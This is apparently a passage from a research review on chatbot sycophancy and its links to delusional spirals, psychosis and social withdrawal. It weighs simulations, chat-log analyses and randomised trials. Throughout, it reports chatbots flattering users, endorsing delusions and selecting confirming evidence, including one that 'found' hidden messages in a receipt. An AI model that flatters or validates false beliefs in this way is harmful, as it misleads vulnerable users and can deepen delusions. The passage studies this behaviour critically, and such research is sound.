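#### A user who knows about sycophancy

Another remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knew the chatbot might flatter her but not how often. She had to work this out from its replies while judging whether vaccines are safe. She was much less likely to become certain of the falsehood. When the chatbot agreed with nearly everything, she noticed and stopped relying on it.

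The user was most at risk when the chatbot was moderately sycophantic. She had no independent way to tell whether a run of supportive replies meant that she was right or that the chatbot was flattering her. When between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, catastrophic spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Economists have described something similar in court, where a prosecutor can secure more convictions by using evidence strategically, even if the judge knows the strategy.

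The two remedies also work less well together than we might hope. A sycophantic chatbot limited to true statements caused more spirals in the informed user than one that could make things up, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery. This may help explain why people such as Eugene Torres carried on after they began to suspect their chatbots.

#### How far the simulation applies to people

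The researchers chose the strength of the evidence and the simulated users' starting belief, and both affect how often users spiral. An undecided user would need 12 more reports of danger than of safety to become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, but a user who began 99% sure that they were safe would need 23. She would also rarely voice the fear, so the chatbot would seldom have a reason to support it. Most people begin sure that they are not prophets, so the simulation explains how a suspicion becomes a conviction better than it explains where such an outlandish suspicion comes from.

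Unlike a delusion, the simulated user's false belief also isn't fixed. If she moved to an honest source after reaching 99% confidence, 12 more reports for safety than against it would bring her back to 50%. Allan Brooks's case was somewhat similar, since he gave up his belief in his mathematical discovery after Gemini told him it was impossible. The user who showed a chatbot articles against its sentience was in a different position, because the same chatbot also judged the evidence. The simulation covers only the conversation, leaving out lost sleep, shame and the friends who might have disagreed.

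### The comparison with folie à deux

In 1877, the French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret gave the name *folie à deux*, or "madness for two", to delusions that two people share. *Folie a Deux*, an article on shared psychosis in a medical unit, lists their three criteria. A more active and intelligent person imposes a delusion on a more passive one, the two live closely together without outside influence, and the delusion is somewhat plausible because it draws on their common experience, hopes and fears. Later psychiatrists added other forms, and current classifications have largely dropped the term.

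Several researchers compare delusional spirals to folie à deux, in which one person passes a delusion on to another. The comparison captures the isolation well, since a person alone with a chatbot hears from nobody who would object. But the idea of an imposed delusion fits badly because, as Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) point out in *Characterizing the spiral*, a chatbot has no beliefs of its own and doesn't start with a delusion to pass on. They treat the comparison as a metaphor for two parties drifting away from reality when nobody corrects them. Au Yeung and colleagues call it the closest existing analogy but doubt that it captures everything new about chatbots. *Speaking to no one* goes a little further, arguing that a conversation with a chatbot can recreate the conditions in which people come to share delusions, even though only one party believes anything.

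The analogy also suggests separating the user from the chatbot, because doctors often separate two people who share a delusion. Suresh Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005), in *Folie à deux*, note that most patients need several treatments, including separation, antipsychotic drugs and psychotherapy. When treatments are combined, it is hard to tell whether separation helped. Similarly, if a man stops using a chatbot in the week he starts medication and then recovers, his recovery doesn't show that the chatbot was sustaining the delusion.

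In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) turned the comparison into a hypothesis that user and chatbot strengthen each other's false claims, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. They tested it by having two copies of GPT-4o-mini talk to each other. One played a worker who wondered whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch, and the other played the chatbot. A third copy rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

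Across 300 conversations, a one-point rise in the chatbot's paranoia predicted a 0.37-point rise in the worker's next message, and a one-point rise in the worker's paranoia predicted a 0.45-point rise in the chatbot's next message. This shows that both sides can escalate such a conversation. But the researchers had told the chatbot what character to play, and in some conversations that character reinforced paranoia. The worker was also simulated, and a real person might have dropped the subject or phoned a colleague.

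### Who influenced whom in the real conversations

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for two-way influence in almost the same logs that Moore and colleagues had coded. They reduced each message to a yes or no for whether it endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model that predicts the next answer from the earlier ones. A delusional message can affect later messages along four paths:

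| Path | Initial strength (log-odds) | Decay rate per turn | Half-life in turns | Average influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. Each effect shrinks exponentially with every turn taken by whoever is being influenced. After *n* turns, the effects of one delusional message are:

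*user on chatbot: 5.68 × e^(−1.51n)*

*chatbot on user: 1.25 × e^(−0.86n)*

The model applies this decay before the first reply, so neither effect ever acts at full initial strength. On the first turn, the user's effect on the chatbot is 1.25 and the chatbot's effect on the user is 0.53. By the second turn, they have fallen to 0.28 and 0.22. They become equal after about 2.3 turns, and on the third turn the chatbot's effect is larger, at 0.09 compared with 0.06.

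For an average participant in a conversation that has so far been free of delusions, the chance that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion is about 7%. If the user endorses one first, that chance rises to about 21%. An endorsement by the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a more lasting influence on users. The half-lives support this, but a single user message still has more influence in total, contributing 1.61 log-odds when added up over all later turns, compared with 0.92 for a chatbot message. By the time the chatbot message has the larger effect, both effects are tiny. The chatbot's average influence is higher in the table partly because chatbots endorsed delusions more often, in 28.6% of their messages compared with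 15.3% of users' messages. The margins of error for the two averages also overlap.

The chatbots' earlier messages influenced their own later ones, on average, nearly three times as strongly as any other path of influence. At about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, this influence raised the odds of a delusional reply at least sevenfold. This makes sense because a model generates each reply from a context that includes its own earlier replies.

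Mehta and colleagues count the two paths between user and chatbot as sycophancy, and treat the chatbot's consistency with itself as separate. If they are right, a developer could make a chatbot less sycophantic and still have one that sticks to a false claim it made 20 messages ago. They suggest testing whether chatbots can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether they avoid endorsing one. However, their model starts afresh with each conversation, so it leaves out any influence carried over by cross-chat memory.

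### Why prediction is not proof of cause

Mehta and colleagues tested whether influence runs both ways by removing the path from chatbot to user and refitting the model. The new version predicted the users' messages significantly worse (p < 0.001). So the chatbot's earlier messages help predict what the user will say, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. Statisticians call this Granger causality, although it is a form of prediction rather than causation.

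A chatbot's message can predict a user's message without causing it. For example, a woman who already believes that her neighbours are spying on her might only hint at it by asking whether a phone can be used as a microphone. The researchers' method labels her question as free of delusion. If the chatbot responds to the hint by saying she is probably under surveillance, she may then write openly that her neighbours are spies. In the data, her delusional message follows the chatbot's, even though her belief hasn't changed.

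Labelling errors can create the same impression. About a third of the user messages that the AI model labelled as delusional were not delusional according to most human raters, and the model missed a fifth of the messages that were. The statistical model treats the labels as correct, so if they miss some of what the user said earlier, the chatbot's messages may seem informative only because they reflect what the user had already expressed.

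The subject of the conversation could also make the user and the chatbot seem to influence each other more than they do. If they are writing about a secret energy source, both will produce more implausible statements for as long as they stay on the subject, as two people would. This could also explain part of the chatbot's apparent influence on itself. Having a very large number of messages doesn't reduce this bias, and all the messages come from 19 people who were harmed.

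The result still gives some support to the idea of a feedback loop. If chatbots had no influence on users and the labels were perfect, we would have less reason to expect the chatbots' messages to improve the prediction. Finding no improvement would have counted against the idea. Stronger evidence would come from changing the chatbot's replies and observing how the user responds. Researchers can't ethically do this with severe delusions, but they have run randomised experiments on sycophancy with milder beliefs. They can also replay old logs to newer models to see how those models would have answered, but this can't show how the person would have responded.

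### Mirroring and personalisation

Chatbots may be persuasive for reasons beyond agreement. Augustin and colleagues propose that sycophancy combines with two other chatbot behaviours in what they call an "amplification spiral". One is linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot copies the user's vocabulary and sentence structure. The other is hyperpersonalised generation, in which it builds new material from the user's history and ideas.

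They illustrate the difference with the case of a man who asked ChatGPT to search a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. ChatGPT sycophantically praised his eye for detail and agreed that the receipt needed a full analysis. It then claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Agreement alone would have left him with only his own suspicion, but these claims gave him what seemed like new evidence involving people in his life.

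Mirroring is the subtlest of the three because a chatbot can do it while disagreeing. If a user calls a theory "the Lattice" and the chatbot replies "The Lattice doesn't fit the measurements", it has adopted the user's word but rejected the claim. Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o in which the chatbot adapted to the user's style almost immediately, while users gradually adapted to the chatbot's. They suspect that mirroring builds trust, but nobody has shown that more mirroring makes delusions more likely.

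Augustin and colleagues describe their proposal as an untested hypothesis and suggest that sycophancy may prove more important than mirroring or personalisation. The simulation by Chandra and colleagues partly supports this. Its chatbot cannot copy the user's style and has no information about her except her last opinion, yet it can still make her certain of a falsehood. So a spiral does not, in principle, require mirroring or personalisation, though they could make one faster or more likely.

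An experiment could distinguish the amplification spiral from sycophancy alone by switching sycophancy, copying of users' style and references to their lives on and off separately, which gives eight versions of the same chatbot. If only sycophancy matters, adding the other two behaviors to an agreeable chatbot should not change its effect on people's beliefs. If the three amplify one another, their combined effect should exceed the sum of their separate effects. For instance, if sycophancy alone raised people's certainty by four points and the other two by one point each, a rise of about six points from all three would mean that the effects add up, while a rise of 12 would support the spiral.

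Researchers have already varied some of these habits separately. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) describes an experiment with chatbots that copy a user's style. It notes that earlier studies linked such copying to greater trust, especially among more considerate users, but that a shifting style can also seem random and reduce trust. Copying a user's style may therefore sometimes weaken a chatbot's influence.

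Personalisation is harder to isolate because it can make a chatbot more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested this using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Giving a model a memory profile of the user increased its tendency to agree by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. In the first three models, personalisation could therefore cause harm by increasing sycophancy. A study that only compared users with and without cross-chat memory might attribute that harm to personalisation itself rather than to the extra agreement.

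*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separates the effect of knowing who the user is from the effect of having had a personal conversation. It uses invented users and varies whether the profile given to the model matches the user, and whether the earlier conversation was personal or purely analytical. The same design could test the amplification spiral if it used real people, kept the chatbot's level of agreement fixed, and measured how certain each person was before and after.

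## What do experiments show when people are assigned a sycophantic chatbot?

Chat logs can't show whether a chatbot's agreement changed someone's mind or only accompanied the change. For milder beliefs, researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to an agreeable chatbot or a different one. A lonely or suspicious person is then equally likely to end up in either group, so in a large experiment the groups start out much alike, even in traits nobody measured. This addresses confounding, and it rules out reverse causation because a participant's mood can't influence the random assignment. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the assigned chatbot caused the difference.

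But we can't tell from the difference alone which chatbot had the effect, since one may have made people worse or the other may have made them better. People can also drop out after being assigned a chatbot, and if different kinds of people leave each group, the groups may no longer be alike.

### Growing sure of a wrong answer

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed 557 people the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but it is tempting to guess that they go up by two. After each guess, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right, and a chatbot then showed them another sequence. There were three rounds. The versions of the chatbot differed in how they chose the sequences:

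| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess, such as 8, 10, 12 | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| As GPT-5.1 does without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the guess, such as 2, 8, 14 | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot. Most of the people who saw random sequences still got the rule wrong, but they had become much less confident. People who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm every guess.

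Batista and Griffiths explain the result with probability theory. Suppose that after seeing 2, 4, 6, 70 people in 100 think the numbers go up by two, 20 think they simply increase, and ten think they are all even. A confirming chatbot gives each person an example of their own idea. Each takes it as new evidence and becomes more certain, but the example was chosen to fit the guess, so on average the split stays at 70, 20 and 10. If *h* is a possible rule, *d₀* the first sequence and *d₁* the chatbot's example, then:

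*average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀)*

The average covers all the guesses people might make and all the examples the chatbot might give in response. Each person feels they are making progress, but on average people get no closer to the truth.

The gap in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The size of the drop in confidence is also uncertain, because 16.1% of the random-sequence group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. The puzzle took about five minutes, and participants had no stake in the answer.

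A fifth version of the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. The choice of evidence may therefore matter more than the praise.

### Political opinions and private quarrels

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the same distinction with political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, a second with one that questioned their views, and a third with one that had no special instructions. A control group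 talked about owning cats and dogs. The second, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones made them less so. People who talked to a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered their chatbot unbiased, while people who talked to a questioning chatbot considered it highly biased.

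The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested facts and validation separately by having some chatbots present facts about the topic and others simply agree or disagree. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while people's enjoyment came from validation. If the same is true outside the laboratory, validation may keep people talking while one-sided facts change what they believe.

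Quarrels are closer to the conversations that worry clinicians, because they concern the user's own life. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On 7-point scales, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than people with the disapproving one, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

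In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person whom users of an online forum had judged to be at fault in a dispute, and read a single reply that was either sycophantic or disapproving. The effects were larger, at 2.07 and 1.55 points on how strongly participants felt they were in the right and 1.34 and 1.04 points on their willingness to make amends. Perhaps people are easier to sway about an imagined quarrel than about their own. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one.

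The evidence for dependence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it measures only what people said they intended to do, after a single live conversation. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 0.61 points more likely to use it again for similar questions, and they trusted it more.

Knowing about sycophancy doesn't seem to protect people much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 2,610 people a sycophantic chatbot and varied only the banner above the chat. A warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly reduced their trust in it, but had no reliable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. By contrast, Chandra and colleagues' simulated user was much harder to mislead when it was modelled as knowing about sycophancy,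 but it had 100 rounds in which to detect the flattery, compared with eight for the people who saw the banner.

### Compared with what?

The 1.03-point difference in the experiment on real quarrels is hard to interpret because the other chatbot disapproved of what people had done. Suppose a man would rate himself 4.8 out of 7 for being in the right if he had talked to nobody. If the sycophantic chatbot raised this to 5.2 and the disapproving one lowered it to 4.2, the difference would be 1 point, but flattery would account for only 0.4 of it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and they found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

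The right comparison depends on the question:

- **A neutral chatbot** presents several views without taking sides. Comparing it with a sycophantic one isolates the effect of active agreement.
- **A challenging chatbot** disputes what the user says. Comparing it with a sycophantic one combines the effect of agreement with the effect of being challenged.
- **No chatbot** gives the effect of the whole product, including any useful information in its replies.

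A developer deciding whether to reduce a chatbot's flattery needs experiments that compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, while a parent deciding whether to ban the chatbot needs experiments that compare using it with using no chatbot.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes an additional study of 1,099 people that compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than people who used the neutral one. Part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot. But the two studies measured different things, and someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

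In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,510 Americans to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either on their own or after a conversation of up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or an especially sycophantic one.

The researchers measured the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the gap averaged 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary). The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap to 0.81, although 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. With the especially sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments supported the participant's leaning, and the gap was 1.00, about the same as with no chatbot.

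In this experiment, sycophancy cancelled a benefit without making people more extreme than they would have been on their own. The ordinary chatbot may have helped because the other 38% of its arguments included points that people had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people's answers more accurate. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did, which is consistent with the finding about one-sided facts in the political experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models in the political experiments had no effect on attitudes, unlike the models instructed to agree or disagree.

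These results don't show that ordinary chatbots are safe for someone who is becoming deluded. A chatbot can usually find a sensible reason to invest less or give more, but someone who thinks he is a prophet needs it to raise the reasons against his belief and keep raising them after he rejects them.

### Three weeks of personal advice

Most of these experiments assessed people minutes after one conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 participants in total, and in the fourth they followed people for longer. The studies that involved a conversation all used GPT-4o with different instructions. GPT-4o tends to agree with users even when it isn't instructed to, so the researchers passed each neutral reply through the model a second time to remove any validating language.

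In the first study, 228 people said what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. They wanted understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second study, however, 391 people discussed a problem with a chatbot, and the sycophantic version gave them more of both than the neutral one. The differences were 0.54 standard deviations for emotional support and 0.73 for validation. The sycophantic version was not significantly better at giving practical advice or new perspectives.

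The third study measured what people expected from their next conversation with a friend, partner or relative. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, participants expected that making that person understand them would take more effort (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 standard deviations). If people acted on that feeling, they would miss a chance to hear objections from someone who knows them, but the study measured only their expectations.

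The three-week trial had 1,364 participants, recruited to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no AI. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations each, on topics where uncritical approval could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic and neutral groups compared as follows:

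| Outcome | Sycophantic group compared with neutral group | Difference in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot for advice | 0.37 points weaker | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | Almost the same | 0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | Slightly lower | 0.08 | No |
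| Intellectual humility | Almost the same | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Slightly higher | 0.06 | No |

Participants felt better after individual conversations with the sycophantic chatbot, but affective well-being (how good or bad people feel) did not differ between the three chatbot groups over the trial.

The difference in social satisfaction is small. A randomly chosen person with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Ibrahim and colleagues had registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. Of their four primary outcomes, only the preference for human advice changed significantly. The satisfaction result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, and it doesn't show that people withdrew from their friends.

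It also doesn't show that using a chatbot leaves people less satisfied than not using one, because 5.51 and 5.70 both come from chatbot users. Dropout is less of a worry because, although about 16% of people in the chatbot groups didn't finish all 12 sessions, the rate didn't differ significantly between groups.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends seem less satisfying when a chatbot makes people feel almost as understood as their friends do. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points less understood by their chatbot than by the people in their lives, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. Statistically, this narrower gap accounts for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots, not the feeling of being understood, so this part of the explanation rests on a correlation. Someone already disappointed in their friends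 might also feel that a chatbot understood them better.

In the trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but no more certain than people with the neutral one, so the challenges probably caused the difference. This counts against a simple version of the delusional spiral, in which every agreeable reply makes a belief firmer, and fits the results of Conlon and Schwardmann better.

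#### Do people prefer sycophancy?

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels, and chose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

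Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the especially sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The two results are compatible, because the ordinary chatbot was already fairly agreeable. People may like agreement up to a point and find more of it tiresome, or they may want more of it when discussing a marriage than when choosing an investment.

### From small effects to psychiatric crises

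Clinicians already cite these experiments when they write about psychosis. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* mentions attitude extremity, overconfidence and reduced prosocial behaviour as known effects of sycophancy. Those effects don't by themselves show that sycophancy contributes to a patient's delusions, because becoming surer of a view on gun control, or a little less satisfied with one's friends, is not a mild form of psychosis.

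Small average effects could still matter. Suppose that proneness to false beliefs follows a bell curve, and that people become ill when they are more than three standard deviations above the average. That would be 135 people in every 100,000. If a chatbot moved everyone up by 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effect on social satisfaction, the number would nearly double to 256, even though nobody would notice the change in a typical user.

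This assumes two things that the experiments didn't test. The first is that delusions are an extreme form of ordinary overconfidence, but they may involve a different process. The second is that people near the threshold of delusion respond to a chatbot as everyone else does. They might respond much more strongly, or hardly respond to agreement at all because their certainty comes from somewhere else.

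An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. The trial had about 340 people in each group, so a five-point fall in one person's social satisfaction would have lowered the group's average by only about 0.015. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the effects were concentrated in people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI, and found no sign of it. But neither trait is a proxy for a history of psychosis or mania.

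The trial was also far too small to detect new illness. At the rate of 26.6 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people a year that Jongsma and colleagues found, the expected number among all the participants over three weeks was:

*1,364 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 × 3 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.02*

By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 88,000 people in each of two groups for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling in the rate of psychosis. The experimental results are therefore not evidence for or against the idea that sycophantic chatbots cause psychosis.

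Participants also used the chatbot differently from the people in the published cases. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) notes that AI-associated delusions often develop over hundreds or thousands of exchanges. In the trial, each conversation lasted at most 20 turns, and the next one started without any memory of it. These limits kept the groups comparable, but they meant the trial did not test the effects of long conversations or memory across chats.

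#### Trials with clinical outcomes

Some recent trials measure symptoms but don't vary sycophancy. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone, and measured depression and anxiety. The two chatbots differ in many ways, so any difference in outcome couldn't be attributed to sycophancy. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) found slightly less loneliness in people who gave up AI for two weeks, but it varied how much people used AI rather than how sycophantic the AI was.

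A closer test would give people with mild depression or anxiety either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot and track their symptoms for months. Even this study would need careful supervision, because a sycophantic chatbot might encourage a depressed person to stay in bed or avoid their friends.

#### Why nobody can run the decisive experiment

The most direct test would be to give vulnerable people a sycophantic chatbot and see whether they became deluded, but this would be unethical because the researchers could not be sure of undoing the harm. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) comes closer to this test than most research. Its participants rated their belief in a conspiracy theory before talking to an AI, straight afterwards, and again after a debriefing. This design is defensible because ordinary false beliefs can respond to correction,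 whereas someone with a delusion might not respond to a debriefing, or might incorporate it into the delusion.

Participants can normally leave a study when it is hurting them, but a person who has lost insight may not realise that anything is wrong. By the time the researchers noticed, the participant might have left a job or attempted suicide. Milder studies are designed to avoid these dangers. Cheng and colleagues, for example, explain in the 2025 preprint of their work on quarrels that they chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress. Experiments need such precautions to be acceptable, but this means they exclude the most important cases.

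Researchers could ethically run the opposite experiment, one that tries to reduce harm. A company with a less sycophantic model ready could give it to a random half of its users and leave the rest with the existing one for a few weeks. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, so a group of a million would include about 700 such people, enough to detect a fairly small change. The company would have to decide in advance how strong the evidence must be before it gives everyone the safer model. It would also need to follow up a sample of users outside the chat, because a less agreeable chatbot might only make people stop mentioning their beliefs to it.

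## Does heavy use cause harm, or do distressed people use chatbots more?

In the experiments on sycophancy, researchers chose the chatbot and kept the conversations short. Outside the laboratory, people choose how long they spend with a chatbot, and how they already feel may affect that choice. Eugene Torres's 16 hours a day of chatbot use may have strengthened his delusion, but the delusion may also have kept him talking.

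*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an early four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to conversations that were personal (such as reflecting on a treasured memory), non-personal (such as learning to budget) or open-ended. Across the nine resulting groups, 981 people completed the study. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

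Neither the version of the chatbot nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But whichever group they were in, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use.

The random assignment supports only the first of these findings. The researchers set a minimum of 140 minutes of use over the month, and most participants roughly kept to it, but a few chose to use the chatbot far more. Comparing those few with everyone else is open to confounding and reverse causation, as in an ordinary survey. On average, participants ended the month less lonely but socialising less. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, we can't tell whether ChatGPT, the time of year or taking part in a study caused these changes.

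The trial's evidence on dependence has two other limitations. About 61% of the 2,539 people recruited did not finish, and those who found the chatbot dull or upsetting may have been more likely to leave. The researchers also did not measure dependence or problematic use until the end of the first week, so they would have missed any change in the first few days.

### A small group with most of the emotional use

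In a companion report from OpenAI and MIT, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) added data from ChatGPT's ordinary users. They used AI classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They compared a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users with "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

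Emotional use was very uneven, even among about 6,000 power users. A typical classifier rarely or never detected signs of it in most users' conversations. In the top tenth, it detected them regularly, and for a few people it did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would therefore be a poor measure of emotional use among the people most likely to depend on a chatbot.

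Phang and colleagues also followed the power users for up to three months. Emotional signs mostly held steady or became less common, but they increased in a small group. OpenAI knew too little about these people to tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in their lives explained the increase.

In the trial, socialising fell and dependence rose significantly among the heaviest users. Their conversations also triggered the classifiers more often, partly because the method flagged a whole conversation if any message triggered the classifier. If each message had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 10% of ten-message conversations would be wrongly flagged, compared with 63% of 100-message ones. A separate analysis adjusted for this.

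Both reports describe an earlier version of ChatGPT. OpenAI surveyed its users in November 2024, and the trial ended before the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### Mistaking a correlation for the effect of a dose

It is tempting to read the trial's results as a dose effect, in which each extra minute makes people a little lonelier. An invented example shows how the same pattern could arise if the chatbot did nothing. Suppose that 100 lonely people score 3 on a loneliness scale and 100 others score 2, and that these scores never change. Lonely people are more likely to talk to the chatbot for half an hour a day:

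| | 30 minutes a day | 5 minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people (score 3) | 70 | 30 |
| Other people (score 2) | 30 | 70 |
| Average loneliness | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Cutting 25 minutes a day would not reduce loneliness, even though the heavy users are 0.4 points lonelier, because the lonely people score 3 however long they talk.

Comparing people who were equally lonely at the start would reveal the mistake here. But that comparison doesn't account for events during the study that affect both loneliness and chatbot use. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also start talking to the chatbot every night, which a questionnaire from the first day could not have predicted.

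### Adjusting for time when time is part of the effect

The opposite mistake is to adjust for too much. Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to a neutral chatbot and 1,000 to a sycophantic one. Sycophancy does no direct damage, but it makes people stay longer, and heavy use harms 10% of people while light use harms 2%:

| Chatbot | Light users | Heavy users | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
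| Neutral | 800, of whom 16 harmed | 200, of whom 20 harmed | 36 |
| Sycophantic | 500, of whom 10 harmed | 500, of whom 50 harmed | 60 |

The sycophantic chatbot harms 24 more people than the other chatbot. But if the researchers adjust for usage time by comparing heavy and light users separately, they find that both chatbots harm 10% of heavy users and 2% of light users. The effect disappears because usage time is the mediator, meaning that sycophancy causes the extra harm by increasing use.

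Adjusting for heavy use can also make a chatbot look protective when it has no effect. Suppose instead that 200 people in each group were distressed from the start, and that 10% of distressed people come to harm, compared with 2% of the rest, whichever chatbot they use. Only the distressed people use the neutral chatbot heavily, so 10% of its heavy users come to harm. With the sycophantic chatbot, 300 people who are not distressed also become heavy users, so 26 of its 500 heavy users come to harm, or 5.2%. The sycophantic chatbot appears to roughly halve the risk because a smaller share of its heavy users were distressed from the start.

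Phang and colleagues summarised an early analysis of the MIT and OpenAI trial that adjusted for usage time. In that analysis, people with either voice version were less lonely and less dependent than people with text. In the later version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of the assigned conditions. Adjusting for time could have produced the apparent benefit of voice if the versions drew different people into heavy use. The engaging voice with open-ended conversation was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users, which is a hint that this happened.

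Sycophancy could harm users directly or by leading them to use chatbots for longer. To separate these effects, researchers could assign each participant a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, with or without a daily time limit. If the limit removed most of the difference in harm between the two chatbots, sycophancy would probably cause harm mainly through longer use.

### Changing how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

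In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a different kind of dose, namely how strongly a model acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. For example, it might joke, simulate emotion, claim to have lived through things or show a personal interest.

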